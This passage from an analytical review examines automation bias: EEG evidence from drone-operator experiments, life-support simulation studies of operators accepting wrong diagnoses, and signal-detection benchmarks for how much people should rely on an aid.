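A better test would keep the reticle's colour and the operator's answer constant. Researchers could take the trials on which the reticle was blue and the operator answered "non-target", and compare those where the object was a target with those where it was not. A difference in the early visual response would then be good evidence that the brain had registered the object itself.

Even that result would not establish that the cue acts only at the decision stage, because the cue might weaken the visual signal without eliminating it. Other researchers have studied this question directly, without AI, and they disagree. Bang and Rahnev (2017), in *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal*, had people judge the average tilt of a series of striped patches, with a cue either before or after the patches. Cues shown after the patches biased answers more than cues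 shown before, even though they couldn't change what people had already seen. Bang and Rahnev found no difference between the two cue timings in how well people could tell the tilts apart, which suggests that the cues changed people's decisions and not their perception.

*Prior Expectations of Motion Direction Modulate Early Sensory Processing* presents contrary evidence. In that experiment, sounds predicted which way a set of dots would move, and the expectation altered visual signals about 150 milliseconds after the dots appeared. *Prior probability cues bias sensory encoding with increasing task exposure* is closer to the drone task because its cues predicted the correct answer, as the reticle does. Those cues also affected sensory signals, and the effect grew as people practiced the task. Drone operators completed 300 trials, so their reticles may have come to influence both what they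 saw and what they decided.

The weaker frontal response is also hard to interpret. The researchers picked out the failed trials after the fact, and a momentary lapse in attention might both weaken an operator's frontal response and make the operator more likely to copy the reticle. The weaker response would then be a sign of the lapse, not the cause of the error. Baker and colleagues also report that low light produced a large, sustained frontal response compared with daylight, which they interpret as effortful deliberation. Both findings could be true if frontal activity rose in low light generally but rose less on failed trials, though "collapsed" would then be a strong word for the weaker response.

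### Letting brain signals vote

Researchers used brain signals to improve group decisions before the drone experiments. *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Aiding Decision-Making* (Poli, Valeriani and Cinel, 2014) describes a system that gave more weight to the votes of people whose EEG and response times suggested confidence. Ten people did a difficult visual matching task, and the researchers combined their decisions afterwards. *Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making* (Bhattacharyya, Valeriani and colleagues, 2021) reports on all possible groups formed from ten participants. Groups with this kind of help were more accurate than ordinary ones. Poli and Cinel also co-wrote the two drone papers with AI cues.

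In the earlier systems, people still cast the votes and the EEG only adjusted the weights. The safeguard that Baker and colleagues tested replaces each operator's vote with the output of a classifier. For each operator, the researchers calculated six measurements from each of the 32 electrodes, such as the maximum voltage and the strength of particular brain rhythms. They kept the five most informative of these 192 features and trained the classifier to predict from them whether the operator's answer was right. The classifier's certainty on each trial became the weight of that operator's vote.

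Teams that used these brain-based votes were right on 68.3% of the misleading trials, 25.7 percentage points more than with an ordinary majority vote. With about 24 wrong cues, that is roughly six more correct decisions. The teams did not do better than their best individual member.

The 68.3% figure may not be reliable. A classifier tested on trials it learned from will appear more accurate than it is. Baker and colleagues describe training and tuning each operator's classifier, then applying it to all of that operator's valid trials, which seem to include the training trials. Choosing the best five features from the full dataset would create a similar problem, which Shim, Lee and Hwang (2021) examine in *Inflated prediction accuracy of neuropsychiatric biomarkers caused by data leakage*. The drone paper is also inconsistent, giving 68.3% in its abstract but 98% in its discussion section,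 which reports that the brain-based teams beat the best individual. The higher figure is probably left over from an earlier draft.

The paper is also inconsistent about which brain activity the classifier used. The abstract emphasises visual activity at the back of the head, while the discussion emphasises F9, an electrode site low on the left side of the forehead that can also pick up signals from eye movements and facial muscles. The later experiments give more support to activity at the back of the head. In the follow-up, the researchers left out the frontal electrodes to avoid contamination from the eyes and face, and in the third experiment Baker and colleagues found that the classifier performed worst when they removed electrodes at the back.

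The EEG results were more modest in that third experiment. The classifier distinguished right answers from wrong ones with 61.4% accuracy in low light, which the researchers compare with 50% for guessing. But more than three-quarters of the answers were right, so labelling every answer "right" would have been more accurate. The classifier labelled 46.3% of the wrong answers as wrong, but also about 35% of the right ones. The EEG signal seems to carry some information about whether an answer is right, but not much about any single decision.

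Small amounts of information can add up in a group. When a simulated team's votes were evenly split or nearly so, weighting them by the EEG signal gave the right answer 57.2% of the time with two members and 88.2% with sixteen. Weighting them by the operators' stated confidence gave 99.4% with sixteen, so confidence was the better guide when errors came mainly from the dim light. EEG would be most useful if misleading cues make people confidently wrong, and the weak correlation in the first experiment suggests that they might. EEG is also available before the operator answers.

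A practical system would also have to work when the AI is right, because nobody knows in advance which cues are wrong. With the first experiment's mix of trials, switching from a majority vote to a brain-based vote would add about four percentage points to overall accuracy through better results on the misleading trials. The majority vote was 99.0% accurate on the other trials, so the brain-based vote would need to be at least 94% accurate on them to be more accurate overall.

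### Instant cues and delayed cues

Baker and colleagues' follow-up, published in May 2026, compared two versions of the AI in low light. One coloured the reticle immediately and was right 78% of the time, while the other was right 90% of the time but coloured it after a delay (for example, 0.9 to 1.6 seconds). The table shows the results for misleading trials, with some calculations for comparison.

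| | Instant cue | Delayed cue |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading trials per operator | about 33 | about 15 |
| Accuracy of individual operators | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Eight independent, equal votes (calculated) | about 50% | about 73% |
| Highest possible score with equal votes (calculated) | about 67% | about 81% |
| Reported accuracy of eight-person teams | 74.1% | 100.0% |

The researchers conclude that instant cues cause "blind compliance", while delayed cues cause a conflict that teams can overcome because their members' errors cancel out. But cancelling errors can't explain the team results, because independent operators who were right 61.1% of the time would form teams that were right about 73% of the time, not the observed 100%.

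Differences between trials cannot explain the gap either. An equal vote would do best if 12 of the 17 operators were right on some misleading trials and none were right on the rest. About 94% of the eight-person teams would then decide correctly on the trials where 12 were right. Given the individual accuracies in the table, the teams could reach at most 67% and 81% across all misleading trials, and both reported figures are higher.

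However, Baker and colleagues gave more weight to faster responses in the teams' votes. This might help with a delayed cue, because an operator who answers before the reticle changes colour can't have been misled by it. The weighting could explain a large part of the teams' recovery with the delayed cue, although it would not help in the same way with the instant one.

Even so, weighting can't easily produce 100% accuracy. If all eight members of a team are wrong, the team is wrong whatever the weights. To rule out such a team, at least 10 of the 17 operators must be right on every misleading trial, and an accuracy of 61.1% means that 10.4 were right on average. The errors would have to be spread almost evenly across trials, and one fast operator would sometimes have to outvote seven slower ones. More likely, the individual and team figures come from different sets of responses. For example,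 the individual figure might count missed deadlines as errors while the team simulation leaves them out. A late cue could well cause more missed deadlines because it gives operators less time to react.

The 100.0% success rate is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from a small number of trials. A team that succeeds on 15 out of 15 misleading trials could still fail about one in five in the long run.

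The 11-point difference between individuals is more believable, but its cause is uncertain because the two AIs differed in accuracy as well as speed. Operators saw about twice as many wrong cues from the instant AI, which should have made them more suspicious of it. If so, the effect of speed could be larger than 11 points. But the delay may not have changed how people respond to a wrong cue. Suppose 40% of operators' answers came before the delayed cue and were right 77.55% of the time, as in the third experiment, and the rest were right 50.2% of the time, as with the instant cue. The average would be 61.1%, which matches the observed figure. Baker and colleagues could test this by separating the answers that came before the colour change from those that came after it.

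Adding brain signals to the speed-weighted votes improved the accuracy of eight-person teams with the instant cue by 7.6 percentage points, or two to three of the 33 misleading trials. With the delayed cue, four-person teams gained 6.9 points. These gains are smaller than the 25.7 points in the first experiment, but the method was better in two ways. The researchers say the classifier voted only on trials it had not seen in training. They also trained it only on trials that operators got right, where a red reticle usually did mean a target. A classifier that had only learned to tell red from blue would have voted for the wrong answer on misleading trials and made the teams less accurate. The improvement is therefore some evidence that the EEG contained information about the object itself.

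The program searched combinations of session phase and response-time limit for the one in which the brain signals separated best. If the test trials influenced that choice, the procedure would still overestimate the gains. The search also selected shorter time limits for the instant cue and longer ones for the delayed cue. The researchers treat this as evidence of two different kinds of failure, but people may simply have answered later when the cue came later.

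The follow-up may not have involved new people. The two papers describe identical samples, and the follow-up's methods section refers to alternating blocks of low and high workload, although the lighting never changed in that experiment. The researchers may have reused the text, or the same operators may have taken part in both experiments. Until that is settled, the follow-up shouldn't count as an independent replication.

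### The missing daylight result

Baker and colleagues write in the abstract of the first drone paper that human-AI teams can fail badly when the AI is wrong, "especially under high cognitive workload". Their experiment could have tested this, because the same operators worked in daylight and in low light. They compare brain activity on AI-error trials in the two conditions, so the AI evidently made mistakes in daylight too, but they do not report how often operators followed those mistakes.

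The third experiment gives a basis for comparing the wrong cue's effect in daylight and low light. If the cue lowered accuracy in daylight by the 34 points estimated for low light, operators would be right on about 60% of the misleading trials, down from 93.8%. A daylight figure above 60% would therefore mean that the wrong cue did more damage in low light. That seems much more likely than the reverse, since the objects were easy to recognise in daylight, but the published results don't settle it.

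If the daylight figure did turn out to be high, the reason might be the poorer evidence in low light rather than workload in the usual sense. Poorer evidence can make it sensible to rely more on the cue. The methods include no questionnaire, such as the NASA-TLX, to measure how demanding operators found the two conditions. An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the objects in daylight and giving operators a second task or less time.

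Accuracy on daylight trials with wrong cues should be easy to calculate from the existing data. The data are not public because of the funder's restrictions, but other researchers can request them from Baker under a data-sharing agreement.

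## How does a wrong cue become a wrong action?

The brain recordings from the drone experiments don't settle whether a wrong reticle changes what operators see or only which button they press. Slower tasks offer better evidence because a computer can log what people look at before they decide.

In the life-support simulation that Manzey and colleagues used, an alarm comes on and the aid displays a diagnosis. Suppose the diagnosis is wrong. It implies that nitrogen is flowing at the standard rate, when the flow is actually much lower. To catch the mistake, an operator has to:

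1. notice the message
2. open the readings that could contradict it (two to four for most faults, each hidden until the operator clicks on it)
3. take in what the readings show and compare it with the diagnosis
4. reject the diagnosis and send a different repair order

An operator may skip the readings, open them without absorbing them, or absorb them but decide that the aid is more reliable. In all three cases, the operator issues the same repair order. Omission errors instead begin with no message from the aid, so the operator has to look for trouble unprompted.

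In the drone task, the object sits inside the reticle, so the operator does not have to open anything to check it. The operator may fail to make out the object in the dark but can hardly avoid looking at it. Explanations that depend on skipped checks therefore fit the life-support task better.

### Five explanations

Mosier and Skitka originally proposed that operators rely on the cue instead of searching for evidence. If this fully explains automation bias, the bias should disappear when contrary evidence is as easy to see as the cue.

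Skitka tested this with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined flying a two-engine aircraft. The on-board computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

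Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to look, not because they discount what they see. The scenarios support this only in part. The students had exact reliability figures and no history with the computer, whereas a pilot has to judge reliability from experience. The average also hides differences between people. In the aircraft scenario, one cluster of students leaned toward the gauges and the other toward the computer.

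In the scenarios, students also seemed to prefer doing something to doing nothing. In the reactor scenario, one source called for an emergency shutdown and the other reported no problem. The averages imply that students sided with whichever source called for the shutdown in nearly 70% of their choices. The aid in Skitka's flight experiments typically prompted students to press a button, so this preference may account for some of the commission errors there. It can't explain errors in the drone or life-support tasks, where both the right and wrong answers require an action.

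In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects of the way automation draws attention away from other evidence. Manzey and colleagues later described how this process can reinforce itself. Each correct recommendation raises the operator's trust, and the operator puts less effort into checking. Because the aid is nearly always right, checking less usually does no harm, and the saved effort encourages the operator to check even less. When the aid fails, trust falls and checking increases. Unlike the shortcut explanation, this one implies that the bias should grow during an error-free run. It also allows for people who look at the other evidence without taking it in.

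Anchoring is the tendency for a final judgement to stay too close to the first answer a person considers. It affects how people weigh evidence, so it could mislead even someone who has looked at all of it. Its distinctive prediction is that the same advice should influence a person more if it arrives before they have formed a view. The drone operators did do better when the wrong cue came late, though anchoring is not the only possible reason.

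People may also compare their trust in the aid with their confidence in themselves. John Lee and Neville Moray developed this idea in the early 1990s in studies of operators running simulated plants. If so, a wrong cue should mislead people mainly on items they feel unsure about, even if they have seen all the evidence and even if their doubts are unfounded. An operator may also notice that the cue contradicts the evidence and knowingly side with the aid.

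Skitka's flight study offers some support for the role of trust. In the report's table of correlations, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer commission errors (r = −.44). Skitka writes the opposite in the text, that students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors.

The last explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less answerable for a task because the machine shares it. Students in the flight study rated statements such as "The [automated monitoring aid] allowed me to off-load responsibility for gauge events". Their ratings correlated with commission errors at .66 and with omission errors at .44. But the students answered after the flights, and someone who had followed the aid all session might well say it had taken over the responsibility. The belief that the aid improved accuracy correlated nearly as strongly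 with commission errors, at .59, so the questionnaire can't separate responsibility from trust.

An operator's sense of responsibility should affect performance even when the aid's reliability and the difficulty of the task stay the same. In a 1998 simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make some airline pilots feel more accountable, but this did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

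Skitka also compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in either kind of error. This is hard to interpret, because a second person might catch some errors but also make each member of the pair feel less responsible. The second student also had a page of multiplication problems to work through.

### What operators had checked before they accepted a wrong diagnosis

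The shortcut explanation implies that people who accept a wrong diagnosis have not looked at the evidence against it. Three experiments with the life-support simulation tested this by logging every reading that participants opened.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey analysed 23 engineering students who each dealt with 14 faults in 100 minutes. The aid diagnosed 11 faults correctly, failed to announce two, and misdiagnosed the last. The researchers had warned all the students that the aid could fail, but 74% still accepted the wrong diagnosis. The study had no unaided group for comparison.

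The students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had checked more from the start. On the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, they opened 89% of the relevant readings, while the students who later accepted the wrong diagnosis opened 49%. This is good evidence that poor checking came before the error. But only about six students caught the wrong diagnosis, and they may also have understood the system better.

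The table compares this result with the two experiments by Manzey and colleagues.

| Experiment | Accepted the wrong diagnosis | Of these, opened too few readings | Of these, opened every reading needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 74% of 23 | 80% | 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 | 7 | 11 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 of 88 | 6 | 5 |

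Skipped checks explain most of the errors in the study by Bahner and colleagues, but only about half of those in the other two experiments combined. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who accepted the wrong diagnosis did not open significantly fewer of the essential readings than students who rejected it. But the students who rejected it spent much longer on each reading than they had during earlier faults, while those who accepted it kept to their usual pace.

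The slower reading was probably a reaction to noticing that something was wrong, rather than what prevented errors, since the two groups had read at the same speed on earlier faults. The students who kept their usual pace don't seem to have noticed any conflict.

The second experiment tested this more directly. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened and how those readings related to each other. Of the five students who had opened everything and still accepted the diagnosis, four could not correctly report what they had seen. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could give no clear reason for following it. Manzey and colleagues call the other four cases "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare them to inattentional blindness, where people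 miss something directly in their line of sight.

Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had needed. All but one of the students who recognised the conflict therefore seem to have acted on it. This agrees with Skitka's view that people rarely discount contrary evidence knowingly, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that they never looked at it.

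The result may not apply to harder judgements. The students had trained for hours, and the readings clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis. A dim shape under a blue reticle is much more ambiguous, and an operator could reasonably give the colour some weight. Anchoring and self-doubt could therefore influence the decision more than in the life-support task.

### Evidence that people remembered but never saw

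Of the four students who looked at readings without registering them, three reported that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as the aid's diagnosis implied, although the reading they had opened was much lower.

Professional pilots have made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which pilots received a false engine-fire message. They had been reminded of five other signs of a real fire, yet virtually all shut the engine down. In the 1998 simulator study, pilots who described how they had reached their decisions were likely to "remember" expected signals that had not been there.

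Such memories have at least two possible explanations. The message may have led pilots to expect the other signals and so misread the instruments at the time. Or the pilots may have taken in very little and later filled the gap with the signals that normally accompany an engine fire. The life-support students answered questions immediately, so their memories had less time to change, but a student who had not taken in the nitrogen reading could still have guessed the value that fitted the diagnosis.

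Either way, people's own accounts don't reliably show whether they checked. An accident investigator who asked these pilots what they had seen could wrongly conclude that several instruments had confirmed the fire.

### How well the evidence supports the attentional model

The feedback loop in the attentional model consists of several links, and experiments support some of them much better than others.

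Working with an error-free aid seems to raise trust. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, one group worked with an aid that diagnosed 20 faults correctly in a row, and their trust ratings rose over the first three half-hour blocks.

The evidence for the next link, that error-free experience reduces checking, is weaker. In the first experiment, students gradually opened fewer of the useful but non-essential readings, but they kept opening about 93.5% of the essential ones, with no significant decline. That looks more like learning to check efficiently than growing careless. Neither the second experiment nor the one by Bahner and colleagues showed a significant decline in checking over time.

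A longer run of correct diagnoses from the aid did not lead to more errors either. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 accepted a wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. This is the opposite of what the model predicts, though with so few errors the difference could easily be chance. A session of about two hours is also a poor test of complacency that might take a real operator months or years to develop.

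There is better evidence that failures make people more careful. Half of the 88 students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start. Two of these 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen a failure. This difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but one more error in the group that had seen the early failure would have made it non-significant. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the essential readings, and the others opened 92.0%.

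After the early failure, students' trust in the aid took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to its initial level, but their checking stayed nearly perfect throughout. If trust directly controlled checking, students should have checked less as their trust returned.

The results of the study by Bahner and colleagues are also hard to explain by overall trust, because some students learned to distrust the aid's alarms but not its diagnoses. During training, the aid had failed to announce two faults to half of the students. In quiet periods, these students opened more readings than the others (19 a minute against 14), and only 18% of them missed the first fault that the aid later failed to announce, compared with 80% of the others. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly and accepted the wrong one about as often.

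None of the three experiments varied workload. Everyone had the same two side tasks, recording a carbon dioxide value every minute and clicking on an icon when it appeared. In the model, workload is one of the conditions that pull attention away from checking, and Parasuraman and Manzey's review supports this for complacency. The further step from workload to accepting a wrong diagnosis is an assumption that these experiments did not test.

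### What should happen when workload rises

A simple formula shows why the number of errors can't identify the mechanism. If an operator rejects a wrong diagnosis only after opening the evidence, taking it in and acting on it, then

chance of accepting a wrong diagnosis = 1 − (chance of opening the evidence × chance of taking it in × chance of acting on it)

Suppose these chances are 95%, 95% and 99%. The operator then accepts about 11% of wrong diagnoses. If extra work cuts the chance of opening the evidence to 80%, acceptance rises to about 25%. The increase is the same if the chance of opening the evidence stays at 95% but the chance of taking it in falls to 80%.

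The explanations do differ over the conditions in which workload should matter.

| Explanation | Workload should increase acceptance of wrong cues when | It should have little or no such effect when |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | checking takes extra steps that a busy person can skip | the contrary evidence is already in plain view |
| Attention | other tasks compete with checking, especially after a long error-free run | the operator has recently seen the aid fail |
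| Anchoring | the advice comes first and the operator has little time or attention to reconsider it | the operator has already settled on an answer |
| Trust and self-confidence | operators lose confidence in themselves but not in the aid | they stay sure of their own judgement, or think the aid is struggling too |
| Responsibility | operators feel that the machine has taken over the task | they expect to answer for the mistake themselves |

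With anchoring, the effect of time pressure could reverse depending on whether people see the cue before or after making a first judgement. If they judge first, their own judgement may become the anchor, and time pressure would make them move less toward the advice, so it could appear to reduce reliance. Operators who see the cue first, as in the drone task, could become more dependent on it under the same pressure.

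Darkness leaves the drone operator's attention free and the object in view, so neither the shortcut explanation nor the attentional explanation clearly predicts that the cue will cause more errors in the dark. The trust explanation does, if operators think the AI detects objects better in the dark than they do.

Workload ratings collected after a task can be misleading, because relying on the aid may change how demanding the task feels. In Skitka's flight study, students who made more commission errors tended to rate the tasks as less difficult. Easy tasks may have made them careless, but following the aid without checking is also less work. To measure the effect of workload, researchers therefore have to set it themselves.

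Comparing responses to correct and wrong cues is another way to tell the explanations apart. An operator who checks a correct diagnosis will normally accept it anyway, so skipping the check matters little unless the aid is wrong. If workload acts by reducing checks, operators should therefore accept more wrong advice but follow correct advice about as often as before. If it acts by making them doubt themselves, they should generally follow more of both kinds of advice.

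Self-doubt can make people follow more right advice without following more wrong advice only if they lose confidence mainly on the items they would have got wrong alone. They would then defer to the aid where they needed it and overrule it elsewhere. The drone operators probably could not be that selective, because their confidence was such a poor guide to their accuracy.

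## Is following the cue more under high workload a bias or a sensible policy?

An operator who can barely make out an object has more reason to rely on a decent aid than an operator who sees it clearly. Following the cue more often under high workload could therefore be a bias, a sensible adjustment or some of each. To tell which, researchers have to work out how often the best possible decision-maker would follow the cue in the same conditions.

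Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, makes this possible. It treats what the operator sees on each trial as a single number, x, which is higher the more the object looks like a target. Targets and non-targets both vary in appearance, so their values of x form two overlapping bell curves. The operator's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. An operator with a d′ of 0 is guessing, and by a d′ of 5 is almost never wrong.

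### How the best policy produces more errors on wrong cues

The ideal observer is an imaginary operator who makes the best use of both the cue and the object. The observer's best policy is to add the log-odds from the cue to the log-odds from the object, provided that targets and non-targets are equally common, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the observer knows how reliable the cue is, and the cue's errors are independent of the observer's.

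Suppose the cue is right 85% of the time. Its log-odds are ln(0.85 ÷ 0.15) = 1.73, which count towards "target" if the reticle is red and against it if the reticle is blue. If x is 0 midway between the two curves, the object's own log-odds are d′ × x. When a target has a blue reticle, the observer overrides the cue only if x is greater than 1.73 ÷ d′. For targets, x averages d′ ÷ 2, so

chance of overriding a wrong cue = Φ(d′/2 − 1.73/d′)

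where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The chance is the same for a non-target with a red reticle. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to an experiment described below, derives the observer's cutoffs in the same way.

| Ideal observer, cue right 85% of the time | d′ = 3 | d′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
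| Right without a cue | 93% | 69% |
| Right when the cue is right | 98% | 99% |
| Right when the cue is wrong | 82% | 11% |
| Right overall with the cue | 96% | 86% |

When d′ falls from 3 to 1, the share of wrong cues that the ideal observer follows rises from 18% to 89%. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, and by that definition this observer over-relies badly. But an operator with the same d′ who overrode more of the wrong cues would also override more of the right ones, and would make more mistakes in total. The observer also isn't taking a shortcut, because it still looks at the object and weighs what it sees according to how reliable that evidence is.

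*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a better standard, defining the appropriate level of reliance as how often a rational decision-maker would side with the AI when the AI and the person disagree. In the example, a rational decision-maker would side with the AI in 29% of disagreements at d′ = 3 and 93% at d′ = 1.

This changes how to interpret the invented experiment used earlier to illustrate a test of the workload claim. In outcome B, accuracy with a wrong cue was 75% under low workload and 45% under high workload. But if the cue was right 85% of the time, an ideal observer with the same unaided accuracy would have scored 73% and 13% when the cue was wrong. The operators under high workload therefore followed the cue far less than they should have. Outcome B would still show that wrong cues cause more errors under high workload, which matters for safety.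 It would show that operators' use of the cue had become more biased only if high workload increased the harm from the cue by more than it would for the ideal observer.

### What would count as a bias

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, give a formal criterion for automation bias. They model a person's final log-odds as a weighted sum of the AI's evidence and the person's own. An ideal observer gives both a weight of 1. Someone who weights the AI's evidence more heavily than their own shows automation bias, and someone who does the reverse shows "automation neglect".

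This criterion takes the evidence a person has gathered as given. An operator who never looks at the object has a d′ of 0, so their best policy is to follow every cue. This operator combines the evidence correctly but may have been wrong not to look, so skipping a check that was worth making should also count as a bias.

The benefit of looking depends on how well the operator can see. Following every cue gives 85% accuracy. At d′ = 3, looking raises accuracy to 96%, which prevents about one error every nine trials. At d′ = 1, it adds only half a percentage point, or one error prevented about every 180 trials. Following the cue without looking is therefore careless in good light but loses very little accuracy in near-darkness.

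Bias can also show in an operator's confidence. Suppose the cue contributes log-odds of 1.73 in favour of a target and the object contributes 1.2 against. The ideal observer follows the cue but is only 63% sure. If the object had instead contributed 1.2 in favour, the observer would have been 95% sure. An operator who follows the cue and feels 95% sure in both cases has ignored the conflict, even though the button press was correct. That matters if low confidence prompts operators to take a second look.

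### The cost of checking and the cost of mistakes

Checking takes effort, and Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show how this changes the best policy. In their model, a person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem alone. Accepting is the better choice if

chance the AI is right ≥ chance the person is right − effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

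If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and the effort of working out the answer is equivalent to losing 0.2 points, a person who would be right 85% of the time does better to accept the answer of an AI that is right 80% of the time. High workload presumably increases the burden of that effort, so it should lead a rational person to accept more advice, both right and wrong. Higher stakes reduce this effect.

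The operator usually makes the effort of checking a cue, while a patient or passenger may suffer most of the harm from an error. Following the cue can therefore be sensible for the operator and bad for everyone else. It seems fairest to judge reliance by the effort it saves and the harm it causes, whoever is affected, and to treat a conflict between the operator's interests and other people's as a fault in how the job is set up.

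Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a person should spend checking an AI's draft. Checking is worthwhile only if the draft's chance of containing an error is above a threshold:

threshold = average time to find an error ÷ (cost of an error that escapes − cost of repairing one)

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and an error that escapes counts as a loss of 600 minutes. If the chance that a draft contains an error is above a threshold of about 0.85%, the best policy is to check until the chance that an error remains undetected falls to that level. If tiredness or interruptions double the time it takes to find an error, the threshold rises to 1.7% and the share of drafts that go out with an error also doubles, although the worker is still following the best policy. When 5% of drafts contain an error, this worker spends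 longer checking, nearly 11 minutes instead of 9. Lijo has tested some of the model's predictions on AI reviewers but not on people.

The difference in harm between misses and false alarms matters even more when one of them could be catastrophic. Suppose missing a target is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The ideal observer should then press the target button whenever the odds of a target are better than 1 to 20. At d′ = 1, this observer overrides 96% of wrong blue reticles, compared with 11% if both mistakes were equally bad, but also raises a false alarm on 78% of the non-targets that the AI has correctly marked blue. If a false alarm could mean firing on civilians, it might be the worse mistake, and the observer should then be much more suspicious of red reticles. Following the cue whenever in doubt may therefore give good average accuracy and still be a terrible policy.

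### How people compare with the benchmark

People tend to follow a reliable aid too little in laboratory tasks. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017), 113 adults across three experiments judged whether an image of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, when the true mix was 52% to 48%. On some trials, an aid gave its answer first. The researchers told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time, and participants learned after each trial whether they had answered correctly.

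People were right on about 84% of trials without the aid and 90% with it, which is less than the aid would have scored alone. An ideal observer with the same eyesight would have scored about 95% with the aid. After hearing the aid's answer, participants shifted their cutoff for answering "orange" in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have (0.54 to 0.60 standard deviations instead of 1.19). With cutoffs like these, people would override roughly two-thirds of the aid's errors, while the ideal observer would override fewer than half. People still made more mistakes overall than the ideal observer because they also rejected too much good advice.

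However, another explanation fitted the data almost equally well. When participants disagreed with the aid, each may have deferred to it a fixed share of the time, however clear the image was. That share would have to range from almost none to almost all across participants, so the average could hide some people who simply copied the aid. Bartlett and McCarley think the cutoff explanation is more plausible, but they would need to vary the strength of the evidence to be sure.

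*Leaving money on the table* (2025) is the most relevant of these studies to workload because it varied both the difficulty of the judgement and the reliability of the aid. Its 127 participants fell furthest short of the ideal when the task was hardest and when the aid was most reliable. The study attributes this to participants not increasing their dependence on the aid enough. If so, harder perception, which is one form of workload, makes average reliance too low rather than too high.

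A rough calculation for the drone task also gives no sign that operators followed the cue more than its reliability justified. In low light, an ideal observer with the operators' estimated unaided accuracy would be right on about 97% of trials when the cue was right and 37% when it was wrong. The operators scored about 92% and 43.5%. The estimate is too rough for small differences to mean much.

*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* also finds that people use aids poorly in security screening, and *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) finds the same for comparing faces. Poor overall performance doesn't show whether people followed the aid too much or too little, since either could cause it.

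In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from 315 people who answered multiple-choice questions, saw a chatbot's response and answered again. People gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight they should have. Part of this shortfall may be an artefact, because the researchers calculated the AI's evidence from its accuracy on each question over many attempts, which participants could not have known. Answering first may also have made people stick to their own view. Agarwal and colleagues also found automation neglect (giving the AI's evidence too little weight) in an experiment with 227 radiologists.

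None of these results covers time pressure. Bartlett and McCarley left the image on the screen until the participant answered, and Agarwal and colleagues set no time limit. People who follow an aid too little when they have plenty of time might still follow it too much under a deadline.

### When the ideal observer's assumptions fail

Operators rarely know how reliable a cue is. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) describes the argument that people adapt sensibly when they check an aid less after it has performed well for a long time. Checking less becomes more dangerous if the aid gets worse without the operator noticing, perhaps because the weather has changed or the enemy has new vehicles.

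Suppose the cue's reliability drops from 85% to 60%, but an operator with d′ = 1 still treats it as 85% reliable. The operator's accuracy falls from 86% to 64%, below the 69% they would achieve alone. For an operator with d′ = 3, accuracy falls from 96% to 92%, only slightly below the unaided 93%.

Poor visibility makes it reasonable to rely on the cue, but it also makes it harder to tell when that is no longer reasonable. Without feedback, the main warning sign is that the cue disagrees with the operator's own impression more often than it used to. An operator with d′ = 3 would need about 30 trials for an 80% chance of detecting this change with a standard statistical test, while an operator with a poorer view (d′ = 1) would need about 200.

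Reporting an aid's confidence doesn't necessarily help the people using it. Participants in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments did no better when the aid also gave the strength of its evidence. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), students chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with an aid that labelled its advice "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They rejected more advice when the label was "somewhat" confident, which helped when the advice was wrong but hurt when it was right, and the labels brought no overall gain.

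Deception is harder to deal with because an enemy can choose when the aid fails. An aid that is right on 85% of all objects may be wrong on nearly every vehicle the enemy has disguised. The 85% average doesn't apply to those vehicles, so an operator who relies on it will make the errors the enemy intended.

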